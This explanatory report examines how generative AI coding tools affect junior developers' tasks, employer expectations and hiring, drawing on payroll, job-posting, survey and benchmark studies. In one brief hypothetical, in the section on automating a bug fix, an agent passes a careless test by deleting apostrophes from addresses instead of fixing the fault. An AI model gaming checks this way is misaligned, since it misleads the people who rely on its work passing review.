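# Generative AI and entry-level programming: what junior developers do, what employers expect of them, and how many are hired

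## What junior developers were hired to do

A junior software developer is a programmer in roughly the first three years of professional work. Companies have long hired junior developers, often straight from university, to do the smaller and better-defined parts of building and maintaining programs. Generative AI, which produces text, images or program code on request, can now write much of that code. People discussing the consequences often conflate the claims that AI can do junior developers' tasks, that firms are hiring fewer juniors, and that AI is the reason. Either of the first two can be true without the third. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of what the job involved before the tools arrived, how researchers decide who is junior, and how most of them compare hiring before and after.

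### From request to release

Teams write most commercial software, and several people work on a change before customers see it. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers save a second delivery address. Someone on the business side writes the request. A developer, usually an experienced one, designs the change by working out where to store the address in the database, what happens to orders already on their way, and which other parts of the system the change will affect. The team breaks the design into tasks, and developers write the code. They also write tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check the result. One test might check that an address without a postcode brings up an error message.

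The developer then submits the code as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the team's shared code. In a step called code review, a colleague reads it and asks for corrections. At large companies, as Raymond and Dillon explain in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), the change must also pass automated tests against the existing system and a scan for security flaws before someone approves its release. The code needs maintenance after release, because customers report faults and connected systems change. Someone has to find out, for example, why the second address disappears when the street name contains an apostrophe.

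Juniors worked on particular pieces of most of these stages. In the shop, a junior might add the new field to the form after someone else had decided how it should behave, write the tests, fix the apostrophe fault and update the help page. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) describes junior tasks as narrower, more routine and easier to review, and places architecture, review and coordination with seniors. One of the senior engineers in *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) similarly said that juniors deliver clear tasks, mid-level engineers handle complexity and guide others, and seniors find simpler solutions to complex problems.

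Junior developers spent less of their day writing new code than their job title suggests. In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon observed eight graduates for 85 hours during their first six months at Microsoft. *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), a post on the blog Third Bit, has notes from a talk in which Begel listed what such newcomers do. They read far more code than they write, and they spend much more effort reproducing, reporting and sorting bugs than debugging them. They also run tests, search documentation, read specifications and ask colleagues questions.

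Raymond and Dillon used a language model to roughly estimate the coding share of technical jobs. The model scored people's descriptions of jobs begun between 2018 and 2022 for the share of listed responsibilities that consisted of writing, completing, testing, documenting, explaining or debugging code. The share averaged 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 22% for quality-assurance engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products. These figures are shares of a job description, pooled over all levels of seniority, and are only weak evidence of how many hours people spent coding.

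Managers also gave junior developers tasks in order of difficulty. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, interviewed 32 developers who had recently joined a team at Microsoft and 15 managers who had recently taken one on. One manager gave newcomers simple bugs or configuration settings in the first week, then small bugs and simple features for two or three weeks, then more of both within a single area for three to nine months. He expected them to design a new feature only after that. In a follow-up survey of managers, 86% said they started juniors on simple tasks and raised the difficulty, while 49% said they did this for senior newcomers. Only 37 managers answered, all at one company, so the percentages are rough.

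The same practice exists outside Microsoft. Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed engineers in South Korea for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, and one engineer's team starts newcomers on a fix as small as a missing full stop. The newcomer adds it, opens a pull request, goes through review and follows the change into the live product. The fix doesn't require a developer, but it takes the newcomer through the team's whole release process once, at no risk to anyone.

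### Why firms paid for beginners

New developers are often not productive for months, as Ju and colleagues note, and they take up a mentor's time. Firms accepted this partly because juniors were a cheap way to get defined tasks done. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) model how firms divide tasks between juniors and seniors. They order tasks from simple to complex and assume that seniors' advantage over juniors grows with complexity. A firm then minimizes costs by giving juniors every task below a certain level of complexity and seniors every task above it.

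Suppose, for illustration, that a senior developer costs $100 an hour and a junior $50. A small bug takes the senior three hours and the junior five, so the fix costs $300 from the senior and $250 from the junior. A redesign of the payment system takes the senior 40 hours and the junior 200, so it costs $4,000 from the senior and $10,000 from the junior. It is therefore cheaper to give the redesign to the senior and the bug to the junior. But if the senior must also spend an hour explaining the bug and checking the fix, the junior's fix costs $350, more than the senior's. Supervision usually cancels the saving in this way during a junior's first months. The balance improves as the junior needs less explanation, and it improves fastest on tasks that are already specified and quick to review.

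Firms also hired juniors because they would need senior engineers later. The senior engineers whom Yu and Moon interviewed traced their skill to this same low-level work. One had begun as a part-time developer doing what he called the menial work: "Writing code as told, debugging every day". Another said that colleagues trusted him with harder problems because he had done the minor ones without complaint. All six interviewees came from Yu and Moon's own networks and were recalling careers that went well. The sample included nobody who had done the same chores and left the trade. Hosseini and Lichtinger, drawing on other economists' work, describe the routine tasks as a "payment" that juniors make for on-the-job training. The firm risked losing a developer it had trained to a rival.

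These motives usually led to the same decision, so a firm seldom had to ask which one it was acting on. Once something cheaper can fix the bug, a firm that wanted only the fix has no reason to hire a junior developer, but one that wanted a senior developer in five years still does.

### Who counts as junior

Large datasets rarely record how long a person has been programming, so researchers use substitutes such as age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) define early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25. They use payroll records, which show people who hold jobs. The records come from ADP, which handles pay for firms employing over 26 million US workers, and the sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

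Westby and colleagues use about 5.7 million online job advertisements for US software developers from January 2019 to March 2025. They count a posting as junior if the employer wants three years of experience or fewer, and senior if the employer wants four or more. Their main analysis leaves out postings that give no figure. Postings show what employers are looking for, but the people they hire may not fit that description.

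The third substitute is a seniority code. Raymond and Dillon, like Hosseini and Lichtinger, take theirs from Revelio Labs, which assembles career histories from public online profiles. According to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, the company averages three scores, one based on a person's current title, employer and industry, one on their job history and one on their age. It then sorts the result into seven levels, from entry level to senior executive. Both research teams treat the bottom two as junior.

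A 35-year-old who retrains after a decade of teaching in schools and takes a first programming job as a junior developer is a junior in the everyday sense. The payroll study puts her in its 35-to-40 age band, labelled mid-career, with people who have programmed since university. The postings study counts her job as junior if the advertisement asked for two years' experience, but excludes it from the main analysis if the advertisement gave no number. In Revelio's data, her title lowers her seniority score and her age and work history raise it, so she could be classified either way. Conversely, a 25-year-old who has programmed for a living since 19 can be counted as junior despite six years' experience.

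| Study | Who is junior | 35-year-old in a first programming job | 25-year-old with six years in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 | No | Yes |
| Westby and colleagues | Postings asking for three years or fewer | Yes, if the advertisement asked for that little | No, if the advertisement asked for four years or more |
| Raymond and Dillon; Hosseini and Lichtinger | Revelio's two lowest levels | Either | Either |

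Most developers are easier to classify than these two, but different definitions of "junior" can still produce different findings about the same event. If firms began to hire career changers instead of graduates, the payroll figures would show fewer young developers, but the count of junior postings might not change. If an employer raised a job's experience requirement from three years to four and changed nothing else, the count would lose a junior posting even though the work was the same. Yu and Moon use "junior" in yet another sense, to mean students and recent graduates who have not started work.

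### Three generations of coding tools

Code completion is the oldest of these tools. In 1997, Microsoft's IntelliSense was already using fixed rules to finish names that programmers had half typed. GitHub Copilot uses a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a developer types a comment or the start of a line, Copilot proposes the rest of the line, a whole function or a test. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a platform that many firms use to store and review their code. It offered a preview of Copilot in June 2021, opened it to individuals in June 2022 and sold it to enterprises from January 2023. The enterprise release matters most for large firms, because they block software they have not approved, and their legal, security and purchasing staff must vet each new tool. Adoption was still gradual after that. By mid-2025,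 62% of the 5,414 firms in Raymond and Dillon's study, all of them already GitHub customers, had bought Copilot.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers could now describe a problem in ordinary language and get back code, an explanation or a suggested fix. ChatGPT ran in a web browser, required no enterprise contract, and reached 100 million users within two months. Westby and colleagues use November 2022 as their dividing line, though they acknowledge that some developers had encountered Copilot earlier. They note that in this period developers tended to take examples and first attempts from the chat and judge for themselves whether the code was right. In December 2023, GitHub made a chat window inside Copilot generally available to organisations, so that developers could also ask about their company's own code.

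A coding agent does more of the sequence by itself. The developer describes a task, the agent edits the files, runs the tests and returns finished code, and the developer reviews it, which is roughly how a senior used to work with a junior. The enterprise version of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, came out in August 2025, and the enterprise version of Cursor, a code editor built around AI, came out in October 2025. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, and the postings that Westby and colleagues collected also end before both releases. The payroll series runs to June 2026 and covers the first months of agents at large firms.

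### Comparing two changes

Developer hiring surged between 2020 and 2022 and then fell back, so simply comparing the years before and after ChatGPT would confuse the end of that boom with the effect of AI. Most of the studies instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that AI should affect with the change over the same period in a group that it should affect less.

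Suppose employers in a city advertise 200 junior and 300 senior developer jobs in the year before ChatGPT, and 140 junior and 270 senior jobs in the year after. Senior postings have fallen by 10%. If junior postings had fallen by the same 10%, there would have been 180, so the actual 140 is 22% lower than expected. The method attributes the 10% fall to the general downturn and the 22% shortfall to whatever affected juniors in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same comparison between young workers in occupations where AI could do much of the work and young workers in occupations where it could do little.

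The comparison depends on an assumption that economists call parallel trends: without the new technology, the two groups would have changed in the same proportion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. To do this, Westby and colleagues plot the gap between junior and senior postings month by month, with October 2022 as the baseline. Similar earlier trends support the assumption, but they do not rule out a second shock that arrived at about the same time as the technology.

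Juniors may, for instance, suffer more than seniors in any downturn, in which case part of the 22% would be due to the downturn rather than AI. One way to account for this is to compare the junior–senior gap in programming with the gap in an occupation that AI affects less, as Westby and colleagues do with mechanical engineering.

AI may also affect demand for seniors, the comparison group. If AI made firms keener to hire seniors, and they would have advertised only 240 senior jobs without it, then the fair benchmark for juniors is 160 and the shortfall drops from 22% to 12.5%. The rest of the original shortfall was a gain for seniors, miscounted as a loss for juniors.

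Much therefore depends on which firms are compared. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms that advertised for people to build generative AI into their operations with firms that did not. Raymond and Dillon compare firms whose scheduled contract review with GitHub came early with firms whose review came later, reasoning that the firms had set those dates before they could buy Copilot.

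## Which junior tasks AI now does, and what is left for juniors

By late 2026, coding agents could attempt every kind of task usually given to junior developers, from fixing small bugs to writing documentation. How much help they needed depended more on how clearly the task was described and how easily the result could be checked than on how junior the task was.

### The junior task list in 2026

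Agents are now very good at fixing small bugs. SWE-bench, a standard test of this skill, gives a model an open-source program and a real bug report, and the model must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that models went from solving a few percent of these problems to nearly all of them within two years. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI audited another popular benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

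Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude and so has an interest in the result, also reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in the company's own systems in April 2026. Those errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it.

Agents do less well when they have to add something to a program and satisfy the people who maintain it. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tests this with grading criteria from maintainers of open-source projects. In its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. A change that fails an essential criterion gets zero and other changes can earn partial credit, so the score is not the share of changes that were good enough to merge. The tasks are larger than in the previous version, where the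 same model scored 54.6%. They are a poor guide to how well agents handle small jobs, such as changing one field in a form.

Cognition reports that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. In the online shop, an agent might build a working form for the second delivery address without knowing that the warehouse's label printer cuts off long street names. A new junior would not know that either, but could hear about it from a colleague.

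Tests and documentation are among the tasks that developers hand over most readily. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026), 331 Microsoft developers described in August 2026 what AI let them do at work that they could not do before. About a fifth of the answers mentioned handing over chores or well-structured work, such as boilerplate (standard code that varies little between programs), pull request descriptions, and repairs to "flaky" tests, which pass or fail unpredictably. Others said that AI drafted technical documents or thorough tests in minutes. Some left low-priority coding to an agent during meetings and reviewed the results afterwards. Fewer than 9% of the 4,000 developers invited replied, and the answers are impressions. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers' reports of their own speed can be wrong even about whether they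 got faster or slower.

AI also helps developers read other people's code faster. One Microsoft developer could start working on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes, when getting to know one used to take several days. The developer still has to understand the program well enough to change it.

Maintenance over many months is harder to assess. On *SlopCodeBench* (March 2026), a benchmark of long tasks with repeated rounds of changes, quality problems accumulated as agents kept working. The benchmark tracks structural erosion and verbosity in the code, among other things. Newer models may do better. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although they did not all agree.

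Agents also now do work beyond the usual junior tasks. Anthropic gives its more experienced engineers a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and lets them choose the method. On the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave Claude, where the engineer could not say in advance what the answer would look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, and the mix of tasks changed over time. The company found that Claude's largest remaining gap was in choosing goals, which juniors were not hired to do.

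### One bug, two ways to use AI

Researchers distinguish automating use, in which AI does a task in place of the worker, from complementary use, in which AI helps the worker do it. The same tool can be used in both ways, as in the example of the online shop's apostrophe fault.

In automating use, a developer gives an agent one instruction to find out why addresses with an apostrophe disappear, fix the fault and add a test. The agent tries O'Connell Street and reproduces the problem. It finds that the program pastes the address straight into a database command, where an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. It changes the code to send the address separately from the command, writes the test and opens a pull request, which the developer reads and approves.

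A junior who wants to make the repair can instead paste the error message into a chat window and ask what it means. The assistant explains how the database interprets an apostrophe. The junior finds the faulty line, rewrites it, and asks which other characters might cause the same error. This is complementary use, and it might take an afternoon.

The shop ends up with much the same few lines of code. Whoever delegates the bug must be able to describe it and judge the repair, and a senior can do both between other jobs. Judging the repair matters because an agent could also remove the error by deleting apostrophes from every address, which would pass a careless test but send parcels to "OConnell Street". A junior can delegate the bug too, in which case AI has automated the repair but the firm still pays a junior to check it. The amount of AI use that automates tasks is therefore a poor measure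 of how many junior jobs AI replaces.

Seniors and juniors both try to keep control of the work when they know the code well. In the interviews for *From Junior to Senior*, seniors delegated small units such as boilerplate and tests, and insisted on changes short enough to review. Juniors split the work into steps so that they could approve each one, or made a fix by hand when they already knew what it was. One junior stopped an agent that was generating test data nobody needed.

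Seniors delegating work to AI is the greater threat to junior jobs. The six senior engineers whom Yu and Moon interviewed in March 2026 consistently reported that AI had taken over routine coding, first attempts at debugging, and documentation, which they might once have given to juniors. A startup founder said he could think of nothing a junior could do better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won a month. Only one of the six partly disagreed. He worked at a large electronics company and could now do most of the juniors' former tasks himself, but he said the juniors' own work had hardly changed, except that they now had AI as well. Yu and Moon suspect that formal training programmes at large firms keep tasks from being taken away from juniors for the sake of efficiency. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one case.

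### Who decides what in a coding session

The largest body of evidence on how people divide work with an agent is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to classify each transcript and compared the results with automatic records, such as whether the session had added or deleted code. About a quarter of the sessions were for writing new code and another quarter for fixing bugs. The rest included running software, planning, testing, data analysis and writing prose.

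The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude responded to each with about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

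The agent thus makes the kind of decisions that juniors used to make. The comparison is loose because a Claude Code user may well be a junior, and Anthropic does not record seniority.

It estimates expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust, while an accountant who cannot program but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that script. The model based its ratings on how precise the user's instructions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

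Anthropic then compared how the sessions ended. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and found hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. The table compares rates among sessions of the same kind, month, subject and estimated value, whose users had the same broad type of occupation.

| How the session ended | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
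|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. Taken at face value, this is encouraging for juniors, who can gain a working knowledge of a firm's products much sooner than a senior's mastery. But the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session went badly and Claude kept correcting the user, the user would look like a novice partly for that reason, which would exaggerate the gap between novices and more experienced users.

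Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software developers, possibly because they are more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant. However, the people in other occupations had chosen to use a coding tool and presumably picked projects within their reach. Anthropic also could not see whether anybody used the code afterwards, and it left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total.

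Over the seven months, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. Sessions spent operating software, which includes installing, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Debugging's share of sessions could fall without developers spending less time on it. If the total number of sessions grew by about three quarters, the number of debugging sessions would have stayed about the same.

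### Shares of code and shares of tasks

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into the company's production systems and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Company leaders have estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments.

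Neither number is a share of engineers or of their work. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) recounts how a widely shared post turned the 80% into the claim that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". The share of code also doesn't show whether people write less of it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude's share is exactly 80%, it wrote 640 of those lines, and the remaining 160 are more than the engineer merged before. But some of those 160 lines come from other automatic tools or from gaps in the tracing, so people at Anthropic may type far less than they did, and one employee had written no code for about five months.

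Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, and Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its later index weights tasks by how long they would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, on this index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index covers different work from the code figure and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but the gap between 26% and 80% gives some idea of how much of the job is not writing code.

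OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished a delegated research task with no human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the rise may overstate the agents' improvement, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

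The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching a long computation for signs of trouble) and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers are not junior developers and their tasks are unusual, so these rates do not apply directly to work on a shop's website, but they give a sense of how often somebody has to step in. At a 46% success rate, a developer who hands over ten such tasks can expect to fix five or six, and has to check all ten to find out which.

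### How juniors decide what to hand over

Juniors have less experience to draw on when deciding whether to use AI. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed eight junior developers and five interns at software companies in Brazil, who had been in their roles for between four months and about two years. They found that whether these newcomers used AI depended most on whether they could check the result, more than on deadlines or difficulty. One junior engineer at a large technology company said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

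This rule divided the work fairly consistently. The newcomers gave AI page layouts, simple database operations, half-remembered syntax, automated tests, initial project skeletons, and cleanup of existing code. They kept architecture, server configuration, anything that depended on several codebases, and business rules, which are requirements specific to the company, such as which customers may pay by invoice. An agent cannot look up a business rule unless somebody has written it down, and a junior who has never learned the rule cannot tell whether the agent got it right.

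One developer at a financial technology company let AI implement a business rule that he had not mastered himself. The client noticed an error, and the team had to roll back operations. An intern used AI to connect a program to Google Maps, which he did not know how to do. He asked a colleague to review the code but still felt uneasy about it.

Bastos and Ribeiro treat these cases as examples of what happens when people ignore the criterion, but the cases may equally show that newcomers follow it less strictly than they say. Most interviewees also said that AI let them finish tasks in languages they had not mastered, and the work they delegated included outside libraries they did not think worth studying. Three of the thirteen interviewees worked in teams whose deadlines already assumed AI use, which leaves less time for checking. The sample is small and came mainly from the first author's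 network, so the study is better evidence of how juniors reason than of how often they check.

In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors also largely stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something, because AI answered those questions. They now asked how to design a solution or whether it fitted the company's rules. One junior still asked the same kinds of questions as before.

### The work that grows

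As agents produce more code, people have to do more specifying, checking and integrating. In the Microsoft survey, 12% of the answers described work that exists only because of AI, such as directing agents, setting standards for their output or building tools for them to use. Several developers said their job had moved from carrying out the steps to defining the goal and reviewing the result. About a quarter of those surveyed had five years' experience or less, but Choudhuri and colleagues pool the answers from all levels of seniority, so it is unclear from their data whether juniors share in this new work or only seniors do it.

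Specifying means writing down what a colleague would once have understood or asked about. For the second delivery address, the developer has to state in the instruction how many addresses a customer may save and which one the shop uses by default. One Microsoft developer expected engineering to consist mostly of refining the criteria for when a piece of work is finished. Another complained that AI "sort of just stops" and can't reliably detect whether the work is finished.

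The work of checking code has grown most visibly. A senior developer interviewed by Yu and Moon said that AI had made code take little effort to generate but still a lot to verify. A Microsoft developer was building a tool to break up proposed changes into readable pieces, because colleagues could now produce a pull request that changed 90 files. At Anthropic, human review had become a bottleneck by June 2026. AI is taking over part of this work too. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it can merge, and estimated that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

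Agents often lack the context needed to integrate code, that is, to make it work with everything around it. The Brazilian developer who had to roll back a business rule also found that AI failed when a system was spread over several codebases. But developers can now cover more of a system. One at Microsoft who had been limited to the back end, the part of a program that users never see, could now handle a feature from end to end.

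There is less evidence that developers talk more to users. One Microsoft developer could build a prototype within a few hours and get quick feedback from stakeholders, whereas a rough sketch of the screens had once taken weeks. One of the Brazilian juniors expected the job to become more about the business and less about code. But AI can also take the developer out of the conversation. Another junior in the same study described a product manager (the person who decides what a product should do) who now used a conversational agent for operations that had previously required a developer.

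## Why faster juniors can mean fewer junior jobs

In several experiments with coding assistants, the least experienced developers gained the most. Because each one now produces more for the same salary, employers might hire more of them. Whether they do depends partly on how much more software their customers want and partly on what a senior can do with the same tools.

### Who gained most from Copilot

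In an early experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without. Differences between participants suggested that the tool could help people move into software careers. But everyone did the same self-contained task, the sort that suits a code-completion tool.

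*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025; published in *Management Science* in 2026) covers ordinary work instead. It combines three field experiments that companies ran while deciding whether to adopt Copilot. At Microsoft, 1,746 developers took part from September 2022 to April 2023, and a random half of them could use the tool. At Accenture, a consulting firm, 320 developers in Southeast Asia took part in the second half of 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to all 3,054 of its participants but randomised the starting dates. After exclusions, the combined sample was 4,867 developers.

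Many developers with access to Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore scaled the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. For example, if a group with access completes 5% more work than a group without it, and a fifth of its members use the tool, the gain per user is 25%. With this method, they estimated that users completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

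Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. The table shows the estimated gains for pull requests, commits (saved batches of changes) and builds (attempts to turn code into a working program).

| Microsoft developers using Copilot | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer time at the company | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Lower job level | +40% | +21% | +29% |
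| Higher job level | +7% | +16% | +13% |

The less experienced group gained more in every comparison, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The groups are also crude, because time at the company was split at the median, somewhere between two and four years, so a veteran programmer who had joined Microsoft a year earlier counts as a newcomer. Long-serving developers were more likely to try Copilot and then drop it, which may have lowered their figures. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot only completed code.

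Other studies do not settle the matter, because they measure different things. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used five. Favourable results were more common when researchers asked developers for their impressions than when they used objective measures or statistical tests.

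### Experienced developers and newer tools

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had sped them up, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points.

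That result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people running several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

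Neither experiment included beginners, so they cannot show whether beginners or experienced developers gain more from agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) offers some evidence. It followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted a tool with similarly active developers a year earlier. Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The gains were larger for less active developers, but these may be beginners or senior engineers busy with work elsewhere.

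In Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions, by contrast, users who knew more about the task succeeded more often. In August, Bennett (2026) described in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* a more direct test of whether AI changes the relative value of accumulated knowledge. Developers at a firm in India work through two blocks of seven programming tasks, and the same AI models attempt every task without human help.

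Even if beginners gain more from AI, they can still lose work to seniors. The bug from the first section takes a senior three hours at $100 an hour, or a junior five hours at $50 an hour. If the junior has settled in, a senior needs only 15 minutes to explain the bug and check the fix. The junior's fix then costs $275 and the senior's $300, so the junior gets the job. If AI makes the junior six times as fast and the senior five times as fast, the junior needs 50 minutes, and the fix costs about $67 including the senior's 15 minutes. A senior working alone needs 36 minutes, which costs $60. The junior is now more expensive despite gaining more from AI, because AI sped up the fixing but not the explaining and checking.

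### Speed, price and demand

The total amount of work also changes, because faster work makes software cheaper and customers may then buy more. Let *a* be the number of times faster that developers work. Each unit of software now takes 1/*a* of the labour it used to. If the price falls in step, it also drops to 1/*a* of its old level. The elasticity of demand, *e*, describes how strongly customers respond to the price, and in the simplest case they buy *a*^*e* times as much as before. Multiplying the new quantity by the labour per unit gives the labour needed, as a multiple of the old amount:

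*a*^*e* × 1/*a* = *a*^(*e* − 1)

If developers work twice as fast and *e* is 0.5, the labour needed falls to 0.71 of its old level. If *e* is 1.5, the labour needed rises to 1.41 times its old level. If *e* is exactly 1, the extra sales offset the time saved, and the labour needed stays the same.

The formula assumes that prices fall in proportion to labour per unit, which requires competition, steady wages and no other large costs. A firm that keeps the whole saving as profit sells no more than before and needs half the labour, whatever the elasticity. The formula also assumes that customers respond to price changes in the same way at every price. Finally, it assumes that the entire job speeds up, which is rarely true. By Raymond and Dillon's rough estimate, coding made up 47% of a software engineer's responsibilities. If AI doubles the speed of that part alone, *a* is about 1.3 rather than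 2, and the labour needed falls to 0.87 or rises to 1.14 in the two cases above.

Nobody knows the elasticity exactly, but the history of software suggests that it has been above 1. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) finds that US software output per developer, adjusted for prices, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has been growing faster, by about 9.3% a year, so firms needed more developers. Their number reached 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. If falling prices explained all the growth in output, these rates would imply an elasticity of about 1.5. That is probably too high, because firms would have moved more of their business online anyway.

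Bessen's count covers developers of all ages, and it might have grown faster without AI. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Their method misses the self-employed, so some of the shortfall may be engineers who now work for themselves.

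Demand can also stop growing as prices fall. Bessen gives the example of cloth, which became so much cheaper in the 19th century that the industry employed more people even as machines took over most of the labour. By the middle of the 20th century people already had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts brought in few extra sales. Demirer and colleagues found a possible early sign of this in consumer software. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more modestly on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the marketplaces they studied. Customers may need time to find the new apps, and the data leave out software that companies buy or build for themselves.

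### A team with four seniors

The formula treats all developers as interchangeable, so it cannot show what happens to juniors in particular. Suppose a team has four seniors, everyone works 20 days a month, and each feature needs two senior days for design and review and four junior days. The seniors' 80 days are enough for 40 features, which need 160 junior days, or eight juniors.

If AI halves the time juniors spend on each feature, the seniors can still handle only 40 features a month, so the team needs only four juniors. All eight stay busy only if AI also halves the seniors' time and customers want 80 features a month.

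| Case | Senior days per feature | Junior days per feature | Features a month | Juniors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| AI halves junior time | 2 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| AI halves junior time, but review takes half a day longer | 2.5 | 2 | 32 | 3.2 |
| AI halves both, and customers want 60 features | 1 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| AI halves both, and customers want 80 features | 1 | 2 | 80 | 8 |

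The team might also hire more seniors. If a senior costs twice as much as a junior and the payroll stays the same, the second case allows about 53 features a month, with between five and six seniors and an equal number of juniors. The firm then spends more of that payroll on seniors and less on juniors.

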